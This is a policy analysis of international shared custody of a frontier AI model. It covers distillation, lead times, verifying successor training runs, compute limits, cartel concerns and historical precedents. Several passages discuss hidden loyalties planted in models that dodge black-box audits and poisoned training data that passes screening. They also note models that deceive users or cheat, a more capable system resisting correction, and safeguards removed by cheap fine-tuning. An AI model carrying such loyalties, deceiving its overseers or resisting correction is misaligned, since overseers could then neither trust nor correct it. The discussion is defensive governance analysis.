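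Adding custodians probably makes distillation easier, because each brings more users with legitimate access. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 4 million answers. A ministry with 10,000 employees who each asked 20 questions a day could collect that many in 20 working days without fake accounts. The ministry would still need a useful mix of questions, and the founders could hide the model's reasoning. But enclaves and divided keys would not prevent this, because the answers have to reach the user.

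Restricting access seems to work. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's best model. The founders could restrict their strongest model just as tightly, but then they would have less to offer countries that might otherwise build their own.

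### How long the lead would last

Even if nobody stole or copied anything, other developers would eventually match the shared model. Raschka puts the best open-weight model's lag at 93 days, close to the four-month average that Epoch AI found for January to May 2026 on its index of general capability.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Barry's later estimate, from October, was 6 to 7 months.

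These figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune them to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of the best recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

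Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less and less computation. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 released three months later have almost the same capability score. Anthropic used an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and DeepSeek 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. Some of that reduction may come from distillation and some from differences between the companies, so the comparison doesn't give a yearly rate.

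*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a fall of nearly two-thirds a year. Suppose the shared model took 10²⁷ operations to train, and the best-equipped outsider can use a tenth of that. The outsider then needs about 3.3 halvings to catch up.

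| What helps the outsider | Time to match the shared model |
|---|---|
| Better training methods | 27 months |
| Better methods, and distillation that cuts the computation to a third | 14 months |
| Both, and computing power that doubles every year | 8 months |

The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the 27 months could be anywhere from 17 to 47. The 8 months in the last row are within the range of lags that researchers have measured. If development elsewhere continued as it does now, custody of one fixed model would probably delay the spread of its general abilities by roughly three to ten months. The delay might exceed a year if nobody could train on the model's answers. A leading private company could catch up much sooner, unless the founders managed to ban outside training.

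Powerful models also become easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier. A small group could then run such a model without a data center or anyone's permission.

### Whether a few months are enough

A short delay can still be worth having. AISI calls it preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Defenders' tools also keep improving during the delay. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of hacking task AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, has been doubling every 5.7 months. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind. On that measure, by the time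 attackers had an open model as capable as today's best, defenders with the newest model could handle tasks about twice as long.

This works only if the defenders have access and can finish in time. Shared custody could help with access if the founders admitted hospitals, utilities and software companies from many countries, though each additional user could also supply answers for distillation.

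Patching in time is harder, partly because attackers can use a fix to find the weakness it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can send an update to most users within weeks, but a hospital may run an old scanner for years without an update.

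Biological defenses can take longer to develop than the lag lasts. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast for a vaccine. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, a six-month lag would not leave enough time for a vaccine, even if researchers knew on the first day which pathogen to prepare for. Mask stockpiles and better ventilation would help against many pathogens, but governments would have to start on them before the model existed.

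## From one model to the training of its successors

A jointly held model would probably lose its lead within a year, and the founders would want a better one. A successor is a model trained from the one in custody, with its help, or to replace it. If one founder could train the successor alone, the divided key and the kill switches would soon apply only to the second-best model.

That founder wouldn't have to copy any weights out of the enclave. If American agencies used their computing time to have the shared model write training software, plan experiments and make up practice problems, they would leave with much of what they needed to train a successor on their own chips. The project could forbid members to use the model for private AI research, but training software looks much like other software, and a careful user could ask for it in pieces.

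### Where someone could slip in an advantage

Under joint training, no founder could produce a successor without the others' consent. Consenting only to the finished model file would be too late, because someone could favor one party at any step of training.

| Step | Who could add a hidden advantage | What the founders would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules | Whoever drafts the document that sets how the model should behave | That no rule or exception favors one country |
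| Data | The company's data team or its suppliers | Where each batch came from, and that the company used nothing else |
| Code | Engineers, and the AI systems that write code for them | Every line, and every change made during the run |
| Computing | The operator of the data center, or its government | That the declared chips did only the declared work |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Anyone who can swap or copy one | That each follows from the one before, and that no copy is missing |
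| Testing | The company, if it knows the questions in advance | Results on secret questions that several founders wrote separately |
| Release | Whoever installs the model | That the installed file is the tested one, and that nobody used it early |

MacAskill's draft treaty covers the first step best, because it treats limits on the model's governing rules as a major decision, and those limits are meant to rule out loyalty to any one country or person. But the United States might at first have enough votes to change them alone. Even a neutral-sounding rule can favor someone. Forethought's work on coups recommends that AI systems follow the law, but nine governments would have to agree on which country's law to use.

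The draft is weaker on the last step. It classes deploying a model as a major decision but doesn't specify whether deployment includes the contractor's own use. A company that finished a successor in March and waited until September for a vote could use it for those six months to design the next one.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a rule that would close this gap. It describes a project run by the US government alone, but its main safeguard would also suit a joint one. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to reject any new training run and any expansion of what an AI system is allowed to do. At set points, the developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. Staff could also trigger an emergency pause.

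### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is a model's trained tendency to secretly favor one party. The model behaves normally for almost everyone, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the loyalty. A shared model with a hidden loyalty to Washington might give Germany slightly worse advice before a trade negotiation, or fail to mention a flaw in Japan's computer networks. If the founders used that model to help build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on.

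Testing the finished model is a poor way to find such a loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside tests mostly missed loyalties planted in small models, while checks of the training data caught them. Founders who received only a finished model would therefore lack the most useful evidence, the training data.

Having the data might not be enough either. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still corrupt a model. The same month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's account of misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they judged the risk to be low but weren't confident that a higher risk would have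 been detected.

Forethought advises developers to audit the model, its training data and the training code together, and to make AI research systems refuse to insert secret loyalties. A joint project has an advantage over a company here because its auditors would come from governments that suspect one another. A German team, for example, would look hard for an American loyalty. The auditors would lose much of that advantage if they all used tools built on the same American models.

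### Checking the records of a training run

There is too much training data for people to read. For each token of data, training takes about six operations per weight used, so Epoch AI's estimate for the Alibaba model implies about 36 trillion tokens. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need more than 600 years to read them all. Software would have to do nearly all the screening, and each founder would need some reason to trust it.

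It is easier to check that the company used the data and code that the founders had approved. Suppose the company's checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 stretches:

1. The company gives the founders a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves it, so that it can't alter the file later.
2. After the run, the founders pick 30 stretches at random.
3. Starting from the checkpoint at the beginning of each stretch, they repeat the training with the approved code and data.
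4. They compare the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

This would take 3% of the original computation. If the company had tampered with a tenth of the stretches, the founders would have a 96% chance of picking at least one that had been tampered with. If it had tampered with only one, they would have a 3% chance of picking it, and they would have to repeat the whole run to be sure of catching it. Repeating the training couldn't expose a loyalty hidden in data that the founders had already approved.

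Protecting the weights during training is a separate problem. The founders could train inside enclaves, or divide the run among themselves with Unextractable Protocol Models, which added 1.6% to the training time in small tests. Either method could keep the contractor from stealing the successor, but wouldn't let the founders see what the model was learning.

The most detailed rules for joint approval come from a proposal to stop AI progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Before any training run of more than 10²² operations, a country would have to hand over all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese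 inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only methods on an approved list and would provide checkpoints on request. The treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Inspecting a declared run doesn't reveal a secret one elsewhere, so Scher and colleagues would also track the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s would have to be at a declared site. Countries would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Hardware-enabled guarantees could eventually do some of this checking, but the draft relies at first on inspectors with continuing access to the machines.

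MacAskill's draft has none of this detail. It requires members to accept "oversight" of large training runs outside the project and doesn't say who would inspect the project's own contractor.

### How a computing limit loosens

Outside the project, MacAskill's draft allows training runs above 10²⁷ operations only with approval, and it rules out approval for models that could automate much of AI research. Governments like limits on computing because they can count operations in advance, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

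But a fixed limit loosens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. The table shows how much computation it would take in later years to match a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, both at that rate and if the threefold gain came every six months, which is ninefold a year.

| Years after setting the limit | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve ninefold a year |
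|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

A model that needed the project's permission this year could be legal without it next year. The figure after three years in the second column is less than a third of the compute Alibaba used in 2025. Ten thousand H100s at full speed could finish a training run of that size in less than two days, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller data centers.

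Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. That equals nearly two years of ordinary improvement.

The draft applies its ban on automating AI research only to runs above 10²⁷, so the ban loosens along with the limit. Below that, a company could train a capable AI researcher without any inspection. Above it, inspectors would have to judge whether a model could "meaningfully" automate research, which involves skills that customers pay for, such as programming and planning experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an evaluation of public models for METR, that these skills are also getting harder to measure.

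The draft lets the project change the limit as methods improve. It doesn't list this among the major decisions, so presumably a simple majority would be enough, which the United States would hold on its own. The United States could then tighten the limit on everyone else or let it loosen.

### How much research AI already does

AI systems were already becoming integral to research at the leading companies in January 2026, when Toner, Beers and colleagues reported on an expert workshop on the subject in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). By November, METR had measured the acceleration of AI R&D at one company, Anthropic, which gave it extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

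Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The founders of a joint project would need this kind of evidence to know how soon the next model was coming, so they could not accept such redactions from their own contractor.

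Researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

1. A model's ability depends on the computation that goes into training it and on the quality of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
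2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labor. Two to three times the output therefore takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup from internal models, which is close to this estimate. Self-reports may well overstate the speedup, and the second step relies on a very simple economic model.

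Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

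The assessment changed forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such fast progress by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their models. After being so surprised, they could be wrong again in either direction, but they get dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 from several different methods.

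METR's estimate is evidence against MacAskill's more recent view that AI will probably speed up AI research only modestly. If the estimate is right, governments also have less time to set up his project.

### Votes at this pace

Treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear arms treaty on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect nine years after the interim one. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments that opened talks on joint training today would have about a year to put rules in place before AI took over the research.

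Votes within an existing project would be quicker, but perhaps not quick enough. If debate over a successor took six months, an outside company moving at Anthropic's current pace would make as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have developers report to the board whenever "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI ran safety tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute would double nearly four times a year. At twice that pace, it would double seven or eight times a year. A board could meet that often, but nine governments could hardly consult their ministers and review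 new code every seven weeks.

Scher and colleagues propose a partial solution to slow voting. In an emergency, the head of their technical body could tighten a computing limit immediately, but the looser limit would return after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved the change.

It might be safer to reverse the default. The treaty could lower the limit by 24% every quarter unless members voted to keep it. That rate matches a threefold annual improvement in methods, and the limit would keep falling even if members deadlocked. It would still fall too slowly if methods improved ninefold a year.

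### Halting instead of sharing

Joint approval of each step makes sense only if the founders should train a successor at all. Scher and colleagues think nobody should train superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. A model's behavior emerges from training and isn't written line by line, so nine governments' approval of a training run would not change the behavior it produces. Nobody can fully explain why a model made a particular choice, and today's models sometimes deceive users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A more capable system with the wrong goals could disable or kill the people who tried to correct it.

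Their draft would put the United States and China on an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and cap further training of existing models at 10²³. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would loosen the limits, as in the table. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and protected whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join would face chip embargoes, sanctions and, if they came close to superintelligence, sabotage or worse.

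MAGIC, the consortium that would alone be allowed to train above a global limit, faces a serious objection, as does any project with such an exemption. If the limit exists because nobody knows how to train more powerful models safely, an international staff doesn't know either. An exemption also makes the limit harder to defend, since each excluded country can argue that it would be just as careful.

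But the halt has become harder to carry out since November 2025. Scher and colleagues thought their limits would be enough "if implemented today". They warned that governments had to stop before anyone trained AI that could do much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people ran existing models in addition to limiting training. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already be near that point. Strong open-weight models are also on computers around the world, and inspectors couldn't supervise every use.

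Lifland and colleagues still think a halt is worth attempting. They want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterward. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

MacAskill replies in the note for Forethought that a monopoly makes pauses possible. A company in a race may lose its place if it stops for three months to study a worrying result, so it has a strong reason to continue. A project with no close rival could stop, learn what went wrong and start again. MacAskill thinks that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving AI. The project could also put off the most dangerous uses and work first on helpful ones.

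The argument depends on how large the lead is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MacAskill would extend the lead by funding training runs up to ten times larger. If methods improve at the historical rate, a tenfold increase in computation equals about two years of better methods, but if they improve twice as fast, it equals only one. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in return for more control over when to stop.

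A lasting monopoly would need much of the same enforcement as a halt, since someone would have to find the chips, inspect the data centers and deal with countries that refused. One plan might even follow the other. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

The plans differ most in what happens when members disagree. Under the halt, training above the limit stays illegal until both superpowers agree to change the rule. Under MacAskill's draft, the founders would adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might require pauses in some circumstances. Where it didn't, the United States could keep the project going with its ordinary majority, because pausing isn't on the list of major decisions.

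If four founders feared the next training run, they could withhold their shares of the key. That would stop the current model and might slow any research that relied on it. It wouldn't stop the run, because a model in training has no divided key until someone encrypts it. To stop the run, the founders would need chips that trained only while enough founders kept signing.

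## Whether shared custody creates a cartel of powerful states

Founding members who kept one another from seizing the model could still act together against everyone else. A cartel is a group of suppliers who agree to limit what they sell so that each earns more than it would by competing. The members of a custody agreement would restrict the supply of the strongest AI, collect the gains and set rules for countries that had no vote. They might also help one another against their own citizens. MacAskill concedes part of this objection in his note for Forethought, writing that his plan would let the United States entrench its dominance through a monopoly it largely controls.

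### Economic, political and domestic versions

The economic version of the cartel objection is that members would profit by keeping AI scarce. Scarcity alone wouldn't prove this, because a safety agreement also restricts supply. If members withheld help with pathogens but sold everything else at close to its running cost, safety would be enough to explain the restrictions. If they charged far more than that, or withheld a harmless model while forbidding anyone to train a competitor, profit would be a better explanation. Governments have joined cartels before. In the early 1970s, Canada's government helped organize uranium producers from several countries to fix prices, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

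MacAskill's plan would distribute gains very unequally even without overcharging. Suppose all 184 United Nations members outside his founding group were in good standing and shared the 10% of equity he sets aside for them. Kenya, with about 57 million people, would get roughly 0.07%. The United States would have almost 800 times as much in total and about 130 times as much per person. Unlike the founders, though, the countries outside the group would not have to pay for their equity.

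In a political cartel, members would bind other countries by rules they didn't follow themselves. Signs would include exemptions for members' armies, or a country losing its good standing over an unrelated quarrel. MacAskill's draft treaty is already lopsided, because a country loses its standing if it attacks a member, but the treaty states no penalty for a member that attacks an outside country.

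Shared custody could also let governments use the model on their own people while the other members help or stay silent. Five of the founders already share intelligence, and in 2015 a British tribunal ruled that the arrangements under which British agencies received communications intercepted by the US National Security Agency had breached human rights law until December 2014, because the safeguards were secret. Similar evidence against a custody project would be a log showing that one member had run searches on another member's citizens that those citizens' own government could not legally run. The draft treaty includes a commitment not to use AI to persecute people at home, but lists it among the benefits to non-member countries, and citizens would have no way to enforce it.

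### The defense of a democratic club

MacAskill and rosehadshar defend a small coalition of democracies mainly by comparing it with control by one country. In a coalition, as in their toy calculation, a would-be autocrat would need accomplices in other member governments, and those governments could be the next victims. A single American project would be no fairer to Kenya than a coalition, and it would have fewer internal checks. The United States would also be unlikely to accept a global vote, so campaigning for one might lead to the United States building AGI alone.

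They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. They infer that admitting every country might make authoritarian control more likely. But 31% is still nearly a third of the public, and people who support a strong leader in a survey wouldn't necessarily help one seize a model.

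Their other argument is about moral diversity. They want people with many different moral views in control, so that at least some are thoughtful and all have to compromise. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 10⁸, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it only about tenfold. But the number of people represented doesn't measure the diversity of their views. Nine rich or fairly rich countries could agree on many questions that divide them from the rest of humanity, such as how much to share.

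The checks among members also protect members better than they protect outsiders. Germany would resist an American attempt to use the model against it, but it would have less reason to risk the partnership over American pressure on Kenya, especially if German companies stood to gain.

### Whether outsiders could enforce the promises

MacAskill's plan would promise countries in good standing equity, paid access, respect for their sovereignty and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. These promises are partly self-interested, because MacAskill and rosehadshar want to give countries that fear the project a reason not to steal the weights, train rival models carelessly or bomb the data centers.

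That reasoning works only while outsiders can still harm the project. Suppose the project gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country. It could then block attacks and do without foreign markets, so it would lose little by breaking its promises. MacAskill and rosehadshar acknowledge that the project might still give power back, for example by publishing the model, but note that it alone would decide.

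Ukraine's experience shows how weak a promise of sovereignty can be without force behind it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Other governments sanctioned Russia and armed Ukraine, but nobody could do the equivalent if an AI project with a decisive advantage broke a similar promise.

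Outsiders would therefore do better to ask for things that members can't easily take back, and to get them before the project takes the lead. These could include computers on the outsiders' own soil and copies of older models. Equity is less secure because its value depends on the members continuing to pay. Courts in the founding countries might enforce some payments, but only while those countries' governments still obeyed court orders.

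### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is the closest precedent for an agreement between countries that have a dangerous technology and countries that don't. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other country that joined gave up the right to build one.

| What the other members expected | What they received |
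|---|---|
| Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Radiotherapy, crop research and, in some countries, power stations, but restricted access to enrichment and reprocessing |
| Good-faith negotiations on disarmament | A rise from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to 70,000 in 1986, then a fall to about 12,000 |
| Fewer nuclear-armed neighbors | Nine nuclear-armed states, against the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 |

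The last row shows a large benefit, which countries without nuclear weapons share. Warhead numbers have also fallen, though all five recognized nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. The fall owes more to the end of the Cold War and to deals between Washington and Moscow than to pressure from the treaty's other members.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the disarmament promise by filing cases against nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Six of those states had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. In 2016 the court dismissed all three without deciding whether any state had broken the promise.

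A smaller group of countries took control of the supply of nuclear technology. India used a Canadian reactor, supplied for peaceful purposes, to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Seven exporting countries then began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Buyers had no vote on its conditions, and many developing countries complained that it was taking back the access to peaceful nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them.

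From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected at first but gave way. This is good evidence that the group acted as a political cartel, since members made an exception for a country that the strongest of them wanted as a partner. The evidence that it acted as an economic cartel is weaker, because the group restricted supply but its members kept competing to sell reactors.

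### The last smallpox stocks

Custody of the smallpox virus is a closer precedent for custody of a single dangerous thing. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by 1984 only two declared stocks remained, one American and one Soviet. They are now in Atlanta and Siberia, and WHO teams regularly inspect both sites for safety.

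WHO's governing assembly, in which every country has a vote, wanted the United States and Russia to destroy their stocks of smallpox virus. Its experts first set a deadline of the end of 1993. This moved to 1995 and then to 1999, when the assembly postponed it to 2002. Since then, the assembly has let both countries keep the virus without a fixed deadline. In 2011 they asked for another five years. Iran and several other countries objected, and the assembly agreed only to review the question in 2014, but that review set no date either.

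The two holders had a serious case for keeping the virus. A defector had described a huge Soviet program to turn smallpox into a weapon, so other countries might have had secret stocks. Scientists also wanted the live virus to test drugs and vaccines. Opponents replied that an accident could restart the disease and that the need for research would never end. American regulators approved smallpox drugs in 2018 and 2021, but the holders kept their stocks. By then, Canadian scientists had built the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, so destroying the samples would no longer remove the danger.

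This arrangement has a good record on proliferation, with no known theft or outbreak from either stock in more than forty years. But the assembly could never have destroyed the virus on its own, because each holder has a complete stock and WHO has the right to inspect the stocks but no physical control over them. A custody treaty that gave outsiders only votes and inspections would probably leave them in the same position.

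### The organization in Shanghai

Countries left out of an American-led project already have an alternative. On July 16, 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Nine more had joined by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of MacAskill's nine founders is among the 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. India has also stayed out.

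Sytnik (2026), in the Russian commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство*, describes a council that any state can join and that gives each member one vote. The council deals only with civilian uses and decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, a two-thirds majority is 26 votes, so in principle the others could outvote China.

China gives up little by accepting equal votes, however, because WAICO has no model to control. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. SESEC also lists training, joint research and matching countries with suppliers, and asks whether members will simply adopt Chinese standards.

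China has also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That would be 27 places a year for each of WAICO's other 37 members if they were divided equally. The more valuable offer is China's open-weight models, which are cheap and can run on a country's own machines. But countries don't need to join WAICO to download them, and none of its listed functions obliges Chinese companies to keep publishing their best models.

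WAICO gives its members an international voice as well. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. But WAICO may be no better than a Western club on the domestic version of the charge. Stanciuc traces WAICO to China's doctrine of digital sovereignty, under which each state chooses its own path in AI. A government that wanted to use AI against its critics could cite that doctrine to keep foreigners from objecting.

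### Whether two blocs would restart the race

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* interprets WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, although China proposed WAICO about five months before the coalition launched. The State Department has drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could lose their place in American initiatives if they join WAICO. It had not sent the letter by mid-August, according to *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* (El-Taher, 2026).

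Many governments would rather deal with both sides. Indonesia, for example, belongs to WAICO, and a data center on Batam will start running 170,000 NVIDIA chips in early 2027. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that Southeast Asian countries can still draw on both systems, and cites the June order against Anthropic as a reason not to rely on Washington alone. While two suppliers compete, neither can easily overcharge or bully its customers. A letter that forced countries to choose would remove much of that protection.

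But the competition that helps customers also makes it harder to pause, which is why MacAskill wants a monopoly. Two rival projects would rule that out. Pax Silica and WAICO don't train frontier models themselves, so they haven't yet created that rivalry. If each bloc built a jointly held model, shared custody might prevent capture within each bloc, but the race between the blocs would probably continue.

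The two blocs could also restrict everyone else while racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the nuclear treaty together as they added thousands of warheads to their arsenals. A similar deal would be harder to enforce in AI. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) notes that governments can count chips and stop shipments, while published models cross borders freely.

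### The case for giving everyone the weights

Supporters of open release would say that all these promises share a weakness, because access to someone else's model lasts only as long as the owner allows. Nobody can take back a file that a country has downloaded. If thousands of institutions have the strongest model, a government that tries to dominate the others will face opponents with the same abilities, and researchers everywhere can examine the model for faults. One corrupt leader or broken treaty can't give a single party control of everything. Ebenezer Dukakis made a similar point in a reply to MacAskill and rosehadshar, urging them to design global governance that could survive many failures at once, especially those with a common cause.

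Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the case from the point of view of poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Most others can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller open one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If rich countries restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign services and unapproved tools, all without supervision. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

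Gomes adds that keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from one of its closed models, with ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. That is a fair warning, although a company can screen the examples or close the account.

The political argument resembles one that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made in 1981. He thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war less likely, because attacking a country that can retaliate is so dangerous. This kind of deterrence works only on attackers who can be located and have something to lose, so it might restrain a government with a powerful model. But published weights would also reach the few people Bostrom worries about, who would destroy civilization even at great personal cost, and deterrence wouldn't restrain them.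 Gomes accepts that the equalizing power of open models and their risks are inseparable.

Publishing the weights also spreads power less evenly than it seems to. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. If everyone had the same model, the United States could still run far more copies than anyone else. A company could publish one model while keeping a better one, and everyone who downloaded the published model would get any hidden loyalty in it.

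Gomes proposes letting the weights circulate while chips check how people use them, with oversight from an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate. This would answer much of the proliferation objection if the chips existed. Until they do, the argument for open release is strong for models whose misuse a society could recover from, but weak for a model that could help one person cause a pandemic.

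### Remedies for exclusion

Most of the remedies that people have suggested address only part of the charge.

| Remedy | Version of the charge it mainly addresses | How members could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and key shares for outside countries | Political | Put pressure on the countries that hold them |
| Citizens' assemblies | Domestic and political | Ignore the advice |
| Expiry dates | Political | Keep renewing the arrangement |
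| Outside audits | Economic and domestic | Classify the revealing records |
| Release of older models | Economic | Keep a much better model for themselves |

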